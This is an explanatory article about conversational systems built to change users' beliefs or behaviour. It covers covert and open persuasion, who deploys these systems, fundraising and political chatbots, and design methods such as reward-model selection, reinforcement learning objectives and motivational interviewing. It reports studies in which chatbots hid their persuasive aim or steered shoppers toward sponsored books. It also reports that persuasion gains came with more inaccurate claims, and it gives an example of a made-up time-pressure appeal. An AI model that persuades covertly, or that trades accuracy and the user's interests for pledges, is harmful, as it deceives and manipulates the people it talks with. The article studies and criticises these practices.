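# Harms from conversational systems designed to change users' attitudes or behaviour

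## What a persuasive dialogue system is

A persuasive dialogue system is a conversational program given the goal of changing what its user believes, feels, intends or does. It may communicate through a website chat, text messages or a talking avatar. Companies and researchers have built such systems to raise money for charity, sell books, canvass voters, get people to exercise and argue people out of conspiracy theories.

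*Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) divides dialogue systems into task-oriented ones, such as technical support, and open-ended chatbots, such as characters in computer games. A task-oriented system has a clear measure of success, which is whether the user's task, such as fixing a printer, got done. A persuasive system also has a clear measure, but the task usually belongs to someone other than the user. A fundraising bot, for example, succeeds when the user donates.

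The requirement that a persuasive system have a goal comes from early work by the Stanford researcher BJ Fogg, who defined persuasion in *Persuasive Computers* (1998) as "an attempt to shape, reinforce, or change behaviors, feelings, or thoughts". A rainstorm leads people to buy umbrellas, but it doesn't persuade them, because nobody intends that effect. Fogg held that computers have no intentions of their own, so a computer counts as persuasive only when the people who create, distribute or adopt it intend it to change what someone thinks, feels or does. Because the definition requires only an attempt, a chatbot that argues for a policy but changes nobody's mind is still a persuasive dialogue system.

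The similar term "persuasion dialogue" has a different meaning in the study of formal argument. In the tradition that *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) follows, a persuasion dialogue starts from a conflict of opinion between two parties, who try to resolve it under rules about what each may say. The dialogue can end when either party withdraws a claim, whereas in the systems described here, only the user's view is meant to change.

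### Open, covert and incidental persuasion

Suppose Ruth, who once gave to a children's charity, gets a text from the charity's chatbot. It says it is a fundraising assistant and asks whether she would give £5 a month. This is open persuasion, because Ruth knows the chatbot's aim. Now suppose she asks the chatbot in her budgeting app about her spending, and it suggests the same monthly gift because the charity has paid the app's owner to have it mention one wherever one fits. This is covert persuasion, because the aim is hidden from her. Persuasion can also be incidental, as when Ruth asks a general assistant what to do with a small bonus and the assistant, which nobody has told to promote anything, gives some good reasons for donating part of it.

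Persuasion is open when the person knows the system's aim, which is easy to confuse with knowing that the system is a machine. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Afterwards, between 98% and 99% knew that they had talked with an AI chatbot, including the people who saw no label. A prominent AI label made practically no difference to how far their views moved (13.1 points on a 100-point scale, against 12.6 without it). Also telling people the chatbot's aim and instructions cut the movement to 6.3 points. So Ruth can know that her budgeting assistant is software and still be the target of covert persuasion.

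Some cases are hard to classify as open or covert. The chatbot in that experiment was told not to reveal its goal, but the researchers had introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so an attentive participant could have guessed it. A system can also make its aim clear through its behaviour, without announcing it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) uses "overt" for a conversation in which the AI argues directly and at length against the participant's position. Participants rated this conversation far more likely to be an attempt to persuade them than a chat about autumn.

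The same researchers built the clearest example of the covert kind. They ran their own general-purpose assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For one group, they instructed the assistant to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) without arousing suspicion, whenever a conversation about a topic such as jobs or money gave it a natural opening. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes a commercial version, a shopping chatbot that steered readers towards sponsored e-books. When the researchers told the model to conceal the steering, only 14.6% of shoppers reported noticing any bias. Whether hiding the aim turns persuasion into manipulation (roughly, influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning) is a separate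 and disputed question.

Incidental persuasion is the hardest of these to define. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations between five language models and artificial users who began with questions from Reddit, then labelled the persuasive techniques in the replies. Of 7,657 replies, 7,654 contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of the answers that people on Reddit had given to the same questions. But the most common technique, found in 68.9% of replies, was "logical appeal", so an assistant that gives a reason for its advice will often qualify. Because the users were artificial, the study also doesn't show whether the replies would have changed anyone's mind. Most of this is probably not persuasion by Fogg's definition.

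However, a small change can turn such an assistant into a persuasive dialogue system. For their stealth treatment, Velez and colleagues made only one undisclosed change to the chatbot's instructions.

### Who is involved

Ruth is the user. The charity is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to communicate with her for a purpose (the EU's AI Act has its own legal definition of the term). The provider is the company that built the texting software. There can be more than one provider, because that company may rent a language model from an AI developer. Third parties, such as the children the charity helps or the partner who shares Ruth's bank account, take no part in the conversation but have a stake in its outcome.

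American election campaigns use the same arrangement. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes how firms such as Convos and Vector Political supply bots that text voters in the style of a candidate, and campaigns deploy them. According to a Republican strategist, in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first message, and the AI responds once the voter answers. The bots also record what each voter cares about, which the campaign can use to shape later messages. The campaign decides whether to deploy the bots, though not always enthusiastically. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, uses chatbots to text voters but told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026).

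Fogg described a version of this scheme in 1998. A technology's persuasive intent can come from its designer, from a person who gives it to someone else, or from the person who adopts it. Fogg's example of the last was someone who buys a calorie-counting computer to change their own eating. I think this distinction is the most useful part of the scheme. It separates a smoker who chooses the goal of quitting and downloads a coach from one whose employer chooses the goal and sends the same coach.

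 The program is identical in both cases.

### From captology to *Persuasion for Good*

The field got its first name at a computing conference, where Fogg (1997), in *Captology*, proposed that word for the study of "computers as persuasive technologies". Early examples included a heart-rate monitor that sounded an alarm when the wearer left a target zone, a museum exhibit that let visitors make hypothetical sexual choices and see their chances of contracting HIV, and a CD-ROM whose cartoon guide praised children for eating vegetables. Fogg sorted them into tools, media and social actors. The cartoon guide, a social actor, is the closest precursor of today's chatbots because it worked by playing a part in a relationship.

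These programs lacked any real model of how people persuade one another in conversation. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) tried to fill this gap by collecting conversations between humans. They recruited 1,285 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gathered 1,017 dialogues. Participants first filled in questionnaires on personality, moral views, values and decision-making style. The researchers then randomly assigned one person in each pair to be the persuader and the other the persuadee. The persuader received some tips and example sentences and had to try to persuade the other to give part of the task payment to Save the Children. The persuadee knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. After at least ten turns, each privately typed in a donation. Of the persuadees, 545 (54%) gave something.

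The team then labelled 300 of the dialogues sentence by sentence and arrived at ten persuasion strategies. Seven were appeals:

- logical appeal: reasons and evidence that a gift will help
- emotion appeal: stories, or attempts to arouse empathy, anger or guilt
- credibility appeal: the charity's credentials and record
- foot-in-the-door: a small request first, a larger one later
- self-modelling: "I will donate myself"
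- personal story: someone's experience of giving or of receiving help
- donation information: how the payment works and how much one can give

The remaining three were questions about whether the persuadee knew the charity, what they thought of the task, and their own experience, such as whether they had children.

Donation information was the only strategy that predicted giving overall. The researchers suggested two possible explanations. Clear instructions may make people more likely to donate, or people who had already decided to give may have asked how to do it and then been told. Nobody randomised the strategies, so the data can't show which explanation is right. Older persuadees also gave more often, as did those who scored higher on agreeableness, care for others, benevolence and rational decision-making.

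Wang and colleagues also looked for matches between strategy and personality, and found, for example, that emotional appeals were associated with more giving among extroverts. They rightly warned against reading much into these matches. Ten strategies crossed with 23 measured traits make 230 pairings, and around a dozen would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

"Persuasion for Good" chose charity donation because the task was relatively simple and the persuasion would benefit children. It also says that good intentions towards the persuadee must come before engineering a system's ability to persuade. The donation task doesn't quite fit this principle, since the person pressed to donate is not the one who benefits. Exercise coaching, which the paper mentions as a later possibility, fits better.

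### What people use them for now

Fundraising has advanced the most since then. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI systems against professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with real money and the same charity as before. The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations.

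Health coaching is an older use. When Fogg searched the literature in the 1990s, most of the systems that tried to change people concerned health, mental health or education. The technology could still be very simple in 2018, when *Domain Modelling in Computational Persuasion for Behaviour Change in Healthcare* described a program in which a user who finds exercise classes boring or expensive picks that objection from a menu, and the program looks up a counterargument. Language models remove the need for the menu and let systems imitate human counselling styles such as motivational interviewing, which leads people to voice their own reasons for a change.

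The e-book experiment is a fair model of how a shop could use a chatbot to push selected products. Political canvassing with chatbots is already a business. Vector Political told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations; about 5–10% of recipients reply. Chatbots that correct false beliefs are so far used mostly in research, where they discuss a conspiracy theory with someone who believes it.

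### From belief to behaviour

"Changing someone" can mean changing their beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Ruth may come to believe that £5 a month pays for a child's school meals. She may feel more warmly towards the charity, which is a change of attitude. She may form an intention to sign up, and tell the bot so. She may also set up the payment, which is a change of behaviour. Any of these changes can fail to lead to the next.

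In the dialogues that Wang and colleagues labelled, 236 of the people being persuaded agreed to donate. When the time came to enter an amount, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had said they would. A study that measured only promises would have counted all 236 as successes.

The link from attitude to behaviour is no firmer. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions, and counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and clicked to sign. Conversations with AI raised both support for the petitions and signing. But across 15 versions of the chatbot in one experiment and eight in another, the researchers found no significant correlation between how much a version raised support and how much it raised signing. With so few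 versions, they could easily have missed a modest correlation. An exploratory analysis suggests why the two effects might differ. Attitudes moved mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. If Ruth already likes the charity, the bot only needs to get her to the payment page and doesn't have to change her attitude.

Even "behaviour" covers a range of actions, from clicking to paying. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, had 576 Americans choose between products on a screen, some after talking with an avatar. All four avatars increased the choice of sustainable products, but only one, a beluga whale, also improved environmental attitudes relative to people who had no conversation. Nobody in the study bought anything. A click in a mock shop is weaker evidence of whether money will leave Ruth's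 bank account than a signature is, and a signature is weaker evidence than a payment.

### Reading the numbers

If 30% of the past donors who chat with the charity's bot go on to give, we learn almost nothing about the bot's effect until we know how many would have given anyway. To find out, the charity leaves out the bot's appeal for a randomly chosen control group of donors. If 20% of them give, the bot's effect is 10 percentage points (pp). The same result can be described as a 50% increase, which sounds much bigger. In the e-book experiment, 22.4% of people using an ordinary search page chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot that tried to persuade them, a difference of 38.8 pp, or nearly a tripling.

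The meaning of a result depends on what the control group did. In the whale study, the control group had no conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control groups chat with an AI about a neutral topic (an active control), so the experience of chatting alone can't explain the result. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure experiment, the control group talked to the same persuasive chatbot but without the label. The 12.6 points they report is therefore a before-and-after change, not a comparison with people whom nobody tried to persuade.

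Researchers also use percentage points to report shifts in average agreement, which can mislead readers. When Hackenburg and colleagues report that elite debaters moved people by 8.3 pp, they mean that average agreement on a 0–100 scale was 8.3 points higher than in the control group, not that 8.3% of people switched sides.

Studies also use different scales, so researchers often compare them by dividing each effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. In the basic income experiment, one SD was about 1.4 points on a five-point scale. A single overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, or about half a point, while eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved them by 0.034 SD, or about a twentieth of a point. Velez and colleagues cite an average fall of 0.45 SD in conspiracy beliefs across nine trials of AI dialogues.

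They also translated their results into a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, and got a swing of 21 percentage points for the overt conversation and 1 point for the stealth treatment. A shift of half a point on the scale could produce a 21-point swing because the translation depends on where people start and where the researchers set the cutoff between a vote for and a vote against. Here they counted "neutral" as a vote against, so a small step from neutral to mild support changed a person's vote.

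## How the system chooses what to say

Suppose the charity's chatbot has asked Ruth for £5 a month and she texts back, "I'd like to help, but money's tight this month." Most designs handle her reply in four steps: estimate the user's state of mind, choose a strategy, write a message that carries it out, and update the record when the user answers. They differ mainly in how they choose the strategy.

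*MA2P* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives each step its own language-model module. A perception module lists what Ruth seems to believe, want and worry about (for example, that she likes the cause and is short of money). A planning module turns a general principle of influence, such as authority or social proof (pointing out that other people do it), into a plan for the next message. A third module writes the message, and a memory module stores the dialogue, the guesses about Ruth and the plans already tried.

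Before the conversation starts, the system picks the general principle with the most past successes in the same domain. Afterwards, an evaluator module judges whether the persuasion worked and, if it did, adds one to that principle's count. Failures don't affect the ranking, so a principle that worked 20 times in 100 attempts ranks above one that worked 9 times in 10. The ranking also stays the same if a user gets annoyed and blocks the system's number.

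### Scripts and strategy labels

In the oldest designs, people write the replies in advance and the program chooses among them. *Designing a Chatbot for a Brief Motivational Interview on Stress Management* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2019) describes one such program, Bonobot, which talked with stressed graduate students. Bonobot searched each message for weighted keywords and chose a reply stored under the keyword with the highest weight. A separate module set the type of reply. In the main stage, Bonobot asked a question about change, then gave a reflection, then an affirmation, and went through this sequence six times. In the paper's example, a student types "I don't know if I can graduate", the highest-weighted keyword is "know", and the reply is "What changes do you wish to make, if any?" A charity's version might store "That must be hard" under "money", and would send it whether Ruth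 was short of money or had just inherited some.

A strategy-labelled system classifies what the user has said, selects a named strategy, and then finds words for it. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) describes a recent example. Its classifier might label Ruth's text a negative reaction to donating. A trained policy would then select one of 27 strategies, perhaps a smaller request, and the program would retrieve a suitable sentence from the donation dialogues that Wang and colleagues collected. If Ruth had asked how to donate, she would have received a stock answer instead. Unlike most newer designs, this one would let the charity read every possible sentence before Ruth does, except where an optional language-model fallback takes over.

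### Simulating the rest of the conversation

A reply that pleases Ruth now may not bring her closer to the system's goal. Look-ahead planning deals with this by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible reply. *Towards a Progression-Aware Autonomous Dialogue Agent* (Sanders, Strzalkowski and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version for persuasion, now of historical interest.

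They first needed a measure of how well a finished dialogue $D$ had gone, which they called its acceptability:

$$\text{ACC}_D = \text{prim}_D + \sum_i \text{Cov}(\text{prim}, \text{attr}_i)\, v_{D,i}$$

Here $\text{prim}_D$ is the donation, $v_{D,i}$ is the value of another attribute of the dialogue, such as how positive the donor's language was, and the covariance measures how closely that attribute varied with donations in the training data. The researchers added these attributes because some people engage warmly but can't afford to give, and they didn't want to score those conversations simply as failures. This reason is humane and fits Ruth's case. But the weights still depend on how each attribute varied with donations, so her good mood counts only to the extent that good moods accompanied giving.

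Next they trained a language model to predict this score from an unfinished conversation. This predictor is the progression function, PROG. At each turn the system generates several candidate replies and simulates $s$ continuations of each, writing both sides of the dialogue for a few utterances. It then scores each candidate $a$, given the history $h$, by the average predicted outcome:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} \text{PROG}(h, a, \text{continuation}_j)$$

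The system sends the candidate with the highest average score. Say it has two candidates for Ruth and simulates two continuations of each. "Could you manage £2 instead?" leads once to a pledge (0.9) and once to an abrupt goodbye (−0.5), an average of 0.2. "I understand. Can I tell you what £5 pays for?" leads to two mildly promising conversations (0.5 and 0.3), an average of 0.4, so Ruth gets the second message.

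The forecasts depend on how closely the simulated Ruth matches the real one. In the team's test, one model played both donor and fundraiser, so the rise in pledges from 38% to 47% of dialogues is weak evidence of how people would respond. The researchers had also removed dialogues in which someone promised an amount and then didn't pay, so the progression function had few examples of broken promises to learn from, although they were common in the original data.

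### Listing strategies in the prompt

A large language model can choose the strategy and write the reply in one step. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a description of the task, limits on its output, the dialogue so far and a list of 31 strategies. They prompted it to interpret the dialogue, infer a suitable strategy and then respond. This required no training and cost about half a US cent per turn.

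The list adds techniques from sales and behavioural economics to the ten strategies in "Persuasion for Good". It includes "door in the face" (open with a request so large that the person refuses, then make the real one), reciprocity, scarcity and time pressure. If the model chose time pressure for Ruth, it might write, "A supporter is doubling every gift made before midnight." None of the three steps checks whether this supporter exists.

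Even a list is optional. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation about a political issue. Six of them described a single approach:

- information: give plenty of facts and evidence
- deep canvassing: draw out the person's views before arguing
- storytelling: use personal experiences and narrative
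- norms: show that other people agree
- moral reframing: tie the position to the person's own moral values
- debate: combine rhetorical devices from parliamentary debates

Another prompt described all of these and left the choice to the model, and the last simply told it to be as persuasive as it could. Because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, they could compare their effects. (The information prompt did best.)

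### Training for persuasion

Prompting uses whatever persuasive skill a model already has. Training can add to that skill, and the simplest method is imitation. Hackenburg and colleagues took 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from their own experiments and trained models to produce similar replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Such a model would tend to answer Ruth's text with what successful persuaders wrote at similar points in a conversation, but it would also copy habits of theirs that had nothing to do with their success.

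The same researchers also built a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. They trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a conversation would turn out to be, given the dialogue up to that point. When the user writes something, the persuading model drafts $k$ replies (12 in one study, 20 in another), the reward model scores each, and the system sends the one with the highest score:

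$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, \dots, a_k\}} \hat{r}(h, a)$$

In this formula, $\hat{r}(h, a)$ is the predicted persuasive outcome if the system adds reply $a$ to history $h$. For Ruth, the drafts might include an apology, a smaller request and a striking figure about child hunger. If the reward model predicts 3 points of attitude change from the apology, 5 from the smaller request and 8 from the figure, the system sends her the figure. Whether the figure is true affects the choice only so far as true figures persuade better. The selection happens outside the model that writes the drafts, so the team could also apply it to commercial models whose internals they couldn't access, such as GPT-4.5.

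A third method, reinforcement learning, lets a system practise and adjusts it towards whatever worked. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to train a fairly small model to ask for donations, haggle over prices and give emotional support. At each turn the model names a strategy and then writes a message to fit it. From each selected point in a practice conversation, the researchers' program tries two strategies with two wordings each and continues all four versions to the end.

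Training can credit the strategy and the wording separately. Suppose that, from this point in the conversation, Ruth's simulated double pledges 40% of the time on average, 50% of the time when the system makes a smaller request, and 45% of the time when it words that request in a particular way. The strategy then scores +10 points and the wording scores −5. After training, the model will make smaller requests more often and phrase them differently.

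#### The objective

All of this adjustment serves one quantity:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[G(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights, $\tau$ is a complete conversation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many conversations. In the donation task, $G$ is 1 if the conversation ends with a voluntary commitment to donate that still stands, and 0 otherwise.

Ruth's conversation could end in three ways. She pledges £5 that she can easily spare, so $G = 1$. She pledges £5 that she needed for the electricity meter, and $G$ is again 1. Or she hears an honest account of the charity, thinks it over and decides to wait until next month, so $G = 0$. Training on $J$ treats the first two endings as equally good and pushes the system away from the third. The word "voluntary" offers some protection against outright bullying, but the judge is another language model working from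 the dialogue, so it can't check whether Ruth needed the money for electricity.

Ruth's interest enters the objective only if someone adds it:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[G(\tau) + \lambda W(\tau)\right]$$

where $W$ measures how well the conversation turned out for her and $\lambda$ sets how many pledges the charity would give up for her sake. Leaving the term out amounts to setting $\lambda$ to zero. Putting it in takes work, because a good $W$ probably needs information from outside the conversation, such as whether Ruth regrets the gift a month later.

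Despite the missing term, a trained system may still be considerate, because the developer of the underlying model may have trained it to be, and much of that training may survive. But nothing in $J$ helps preserve considerate habits when they reduce the number of pledges.

For the emotional-support task, Ma and colleagues used a different $G$, scoring each conversation by how much the user's emotions improved and how feasible the resulting plan of action was, so the user's interest was part of the goal. Training raised the share of "soften" strategies in that task from 43.2% to 54.4%. In the donation task, the same algorithm raised the share of "advance" strategies, which press towards a commitment, from 25.8% to 33.6%. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the reward probably contributed to the different results.

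#### Practising on simulated people

Reinforcement learning needs more conversations than most researchers can hold with people, so the system usually practises with another language model. Ma and colleagues' simulator tracks each simulated user's beliefs, desires, intentions and mood. Attempts at influence can move the beliefs in either direction, while small talk doesn't change them. The team has not yet calibrated these changes against real people.

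Simpler simulators seriously understate the resistance of customers who end up not buying, as Chen (2026) found in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*. Chen used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At chosen points, Chen gave a simulator the real conversation so far, asked it for the customer's next message, and compared that with the customer's real reply. The simulator matched eventual buyers almost exactly. But eventual non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages and only 13.5% of the simulated ones, and they weighed up the purchase in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones.

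Telling the simulator that it could lose interest made its buyers too reluctant, so the gap between the two groups barely narrowed. Nozue and colleagues instructed simulated donors to resist, but dropped the instruction because it made the donors repetitive.

The real Ruth might say that money is tight and stop replying, whereas a simulated Ruth asks how the charity would spend her £5. A system trained on conversations with the simulated Ruth will learn to keep going after an objection.

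### Personalisation

A system can also adapt its message to the user. Hackenburg and colleagues tried this in three ways. They put the user's starting opinion and reasons into the prompt. They fine-tuned models on conversations accompanied by this information and details such as age, education, ideology and party. They also gave the same details to the reward model so that it could predict which draft would work best on that user. The gains were small, under one percentage point for each method. The charity might supply Ruth's giving history, and the reward model might then score a draft higher if it thanks her for her last gift.

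Zeng and colleagues infer the personal details instead of asking for them. At every turn, their system uses the latest exchange to update its estimate of 81 numbers representing the user's personality, values and other traits. The policy that selects the strategy receives these numbers along with the dialogue. One remark about a tight month is weak evidence about anyone's personality, but the estimate may still help if it captures something useful about the user's mood.

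Their reward has three parts:

$$r_t = 0.4\, r_{\text{agree}} + 0.4\, r_{\text{donate}} - 0.2\, r_{\text{change}}$$

The formula rewards the system when the user agrees and when the user donates, and penalises it when the user changes their mind. The researchers added the penalty to discourage fickle commitments, and a charity has good reason to want pledges that last. But the penalty also applies if Ruth agrees, checks her bank balance and backs out, and the formula has no term for her interests.

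### Motivational interviewing

The designs so far mostly make a case to the user. In motivational interviewing, a counselling style that began in the treatment of addiction, the counsellor instead tries to get the client to make the case for change. The method assumes that people with a habit to change usually want both to change and to stay as they are. If the counsellor argues for change, the client tends to defend the habit and ends up more attached to it.

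A session has four tasks, which Borsari, Delacruz and colleagues (2026) set out in *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing*. The counsellor engages the client, focuses the conversation on one behaviour, evokes the client's own arguments for changing it, and helps to plan the change. The main tools are these:

- open questions, which invite more than a yes or no ("What worries you about smoking?")
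- reflections, which give back what the client said, either simply or with some added meaning
- affirmations, which point to the client's strengths or efforts
- summaries, which gather up what the client has said so far

The counsellor uses these tools while listening for two kinds of statement. Change talk favours changing, by expressing a desire, reason or need to change, a belief that one can, or a commitment to do so. Sustain talk favours staying the same. According to the theory, more change talk and less sustain talk make a later change in behaviour more likely, and studies have found that clients who voice a greater proportion of change talk reduce risky behaviour more.

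Ruth's text contains both. "I'd like to help" is change talk, if the change is becoming a donor, and "money's tight" is sustain talk. A chatbot using this style might answer, "Even in a difficult month, you're thinking about these children. What would you most like a gift to do for them?" This reply reflects the half of her sentence that favours giving, and almost any answer to its question will be a reason to give, although the chatbot hasn't made an argument or contradicted her. The chatbot could as easily have asked what she would have to go without.

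This selectivity is part of the method. *From concepts to treatment*, a dialogue between a researcher and an addiction clinician, describes the strategy as deliberately evoking and reinforcing change talk, while responding to sustain talk respectfully but without strengthening it. The rules for counting these statements also favour change talk. The coding guide in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) counts a client's mere agreement with change talk offered by the counsellor as change talk. If the bot suggested that Ruth would feel good about helping and she replied "I suppose so", that would count.

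Practitioners disagree about whether to call motivational interviewing persuasion. *Motivational interviewing for genetic counseling* describes the method as "at its core persuasive": it is directional, because the conversation has a goal, but rarely directive, because the counsellor doesn't take over the decision. *Training medical students in motivational interviewing using a blended learning approach* instead describes it as helping patients to find changes that they themselves consider desirable, not convincing them to do what the doctor thinks best.

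Much of the disagreement goes away once we ask who chose the goal. Unlike a smoker who comes for help quitting, Ruth didn't ask for help becoming a donor. The same questions and reflections would move her towards a goal the charity chose, and because she states the reasons in her own words, she may find the steering harder to notice than an argument.

### Teaching a model to interview

Bonobot followed a fixed sequence of interviewing moves. In *Few-shot Dialogue Strategy Learning for Motivational Interviewing via Inductive Reasoning* (2024), Xie, Majumder and colleagues instead had language models work out rules from just five dialogues with expert counsellors. The models are now old, but the method is easy to follow.

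Suppose a client in one of the dialogues says that she would like to exercise but has no time, and the expert asks what a good week would look like. One model answers without any guidance and suggests ten-minute walks. A second model compares this with the expert's reply and finds them too different. A third model writes a rule to bring the first model's reply closer to the expert's, such as "when the client is hesitant about change, ask an open question and don't give advice". The first model tries again with the rule. The cycle repeats until its reply resembles the expert's or it reaches a fixed limit on attempts. The system then stores the rule with a description of the situation it suits, and moves on to the next expert reply.

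During a conversation, the system describes the current situation, retrieves the ten most similar stored situations, and has a language model pick the most suitable of their rules and follow it. Ruth's text would probably match the rule about hesitant clients, and she might get the reply "What's making this month difficult?" The rule comes from counselling for problems such as drinking and smoking, but the system would apply it to fundraising too.

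In newer systems, developers train the reasoning that comes before the reply. For *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) used a strong model to reconstruct what expert counsellors might have been thinking before each reply, and collected 31,444 of these invented thoughts. They then trained a small model to produce similar ones. Before each turn, the small model writes a note on the client's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and trust, and names a strategy. A general-purpose model reads the note and writes the reply.

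Reinforcement learning rewarded the small model for covering all these points, agreeing with the reconstructed thoughts and reasoning coherently. The reward did not depend on whether the client moved towards change. This is probably a safer objective than counting pledges, because the model loses no reward when a conversation follows good practice but leaves the client undecided.

Other current systems use older components or plain instructions. Borsari and colleagues' smoking chatbot uses classifiers to recognise topics and change talk, and decision trees to choose a response. It responded only to the latest message and could easily lose track of the conversation, so the team gave it templates for 12 themed sessions. The model's coaching instructions in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) call for "selective summaries" that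 reinforce key change talk.

Prompting alone can produce a technically skilled interviewer. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues had models rewrite the counsellor's side of 34 real addiction sessions and scored the results on a standard scale for human counsellors. The best model ranked first in 26 sessions, ahead of the psychiatrist who had conducted them. About 96% of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's. But the models used far more words, and the researchers point out that a simple "yeah" can be the better reply yet earns no credit on the scale. Because the clients' words were fixed, the test couldn't show whether any of them would have changed.

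Change talk is a closer measure of the effect on the client, but it is still ambiguous. In *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025), a diet-counselling model drew 19 statements of commitment late in its conversations, and sustain talk disappeared. The participants may have resolved their doubts, or the conversation may have given them fewer and fewer chances to voice them. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* adds that people can produce change talk under pressure, for instance out of guilt, so it doesn't prove that they chose willingly. A system that measured its own success by change talk would count Ruth's "I really should" as a success.

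## How much these conversations change people

In experiments, a ten-minute conversation with a persuasive AI moves people's stated views on a political issue by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale. These conversations also get people to sign petitions and give away small sums of money. Most of the change in views disappears within months. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to talk, so the effect on people who are free to ignore these systems is less clear.

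### What makes a system more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports the largest experiments, which ran between December 2024 and May 2025. Across three studies, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a statement, talked with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. Participants earned their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. On average, the chatbots raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

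The team compared different models, training methods and prompts, and estimated how much each change added:

| Change to the system | Extra movement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of a freely downloadable model | 2.3 |
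| A prompt to give facts and evidence instead of a bare instruction to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of a commercial model | 0.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning a downloadable model on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Personalisation, the focus of much of the worry about AI persuasion, added less than half a point. Model size mattered more, and post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text, could matter more still. The two versions of GPT-4o in the table are probably the same size, but the difference between them was greater than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. A charity's bot could therefore become noticeably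 more or less persuasive overnight because the provider has updated the underlying model, even if the charity has changed nothing.

A deployer doesn't need a leading model either. Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a laptop. When a reward model chose its replies, its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training they had tested would shift people's views by 15.9 points overall, and by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. The models they tested are now well behind the leading ones, so newer systems could exceed this estimate.

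### More claims, less accuracy

The prompt that asked for facts and evidence probably worked because it led the models to make more claims. Under this prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Some prompts based on well-known theories did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive, including one that had the model appeal to the person's moral values and one that had it draw out their views before arguing.

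The team checked the 466,769 claims using a language model with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasiveness rose. When the prompt asked for facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one but less accurate, by 12.5 percentage points.

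The most persuasive combinations averaged 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one for the average version of the chatbot.

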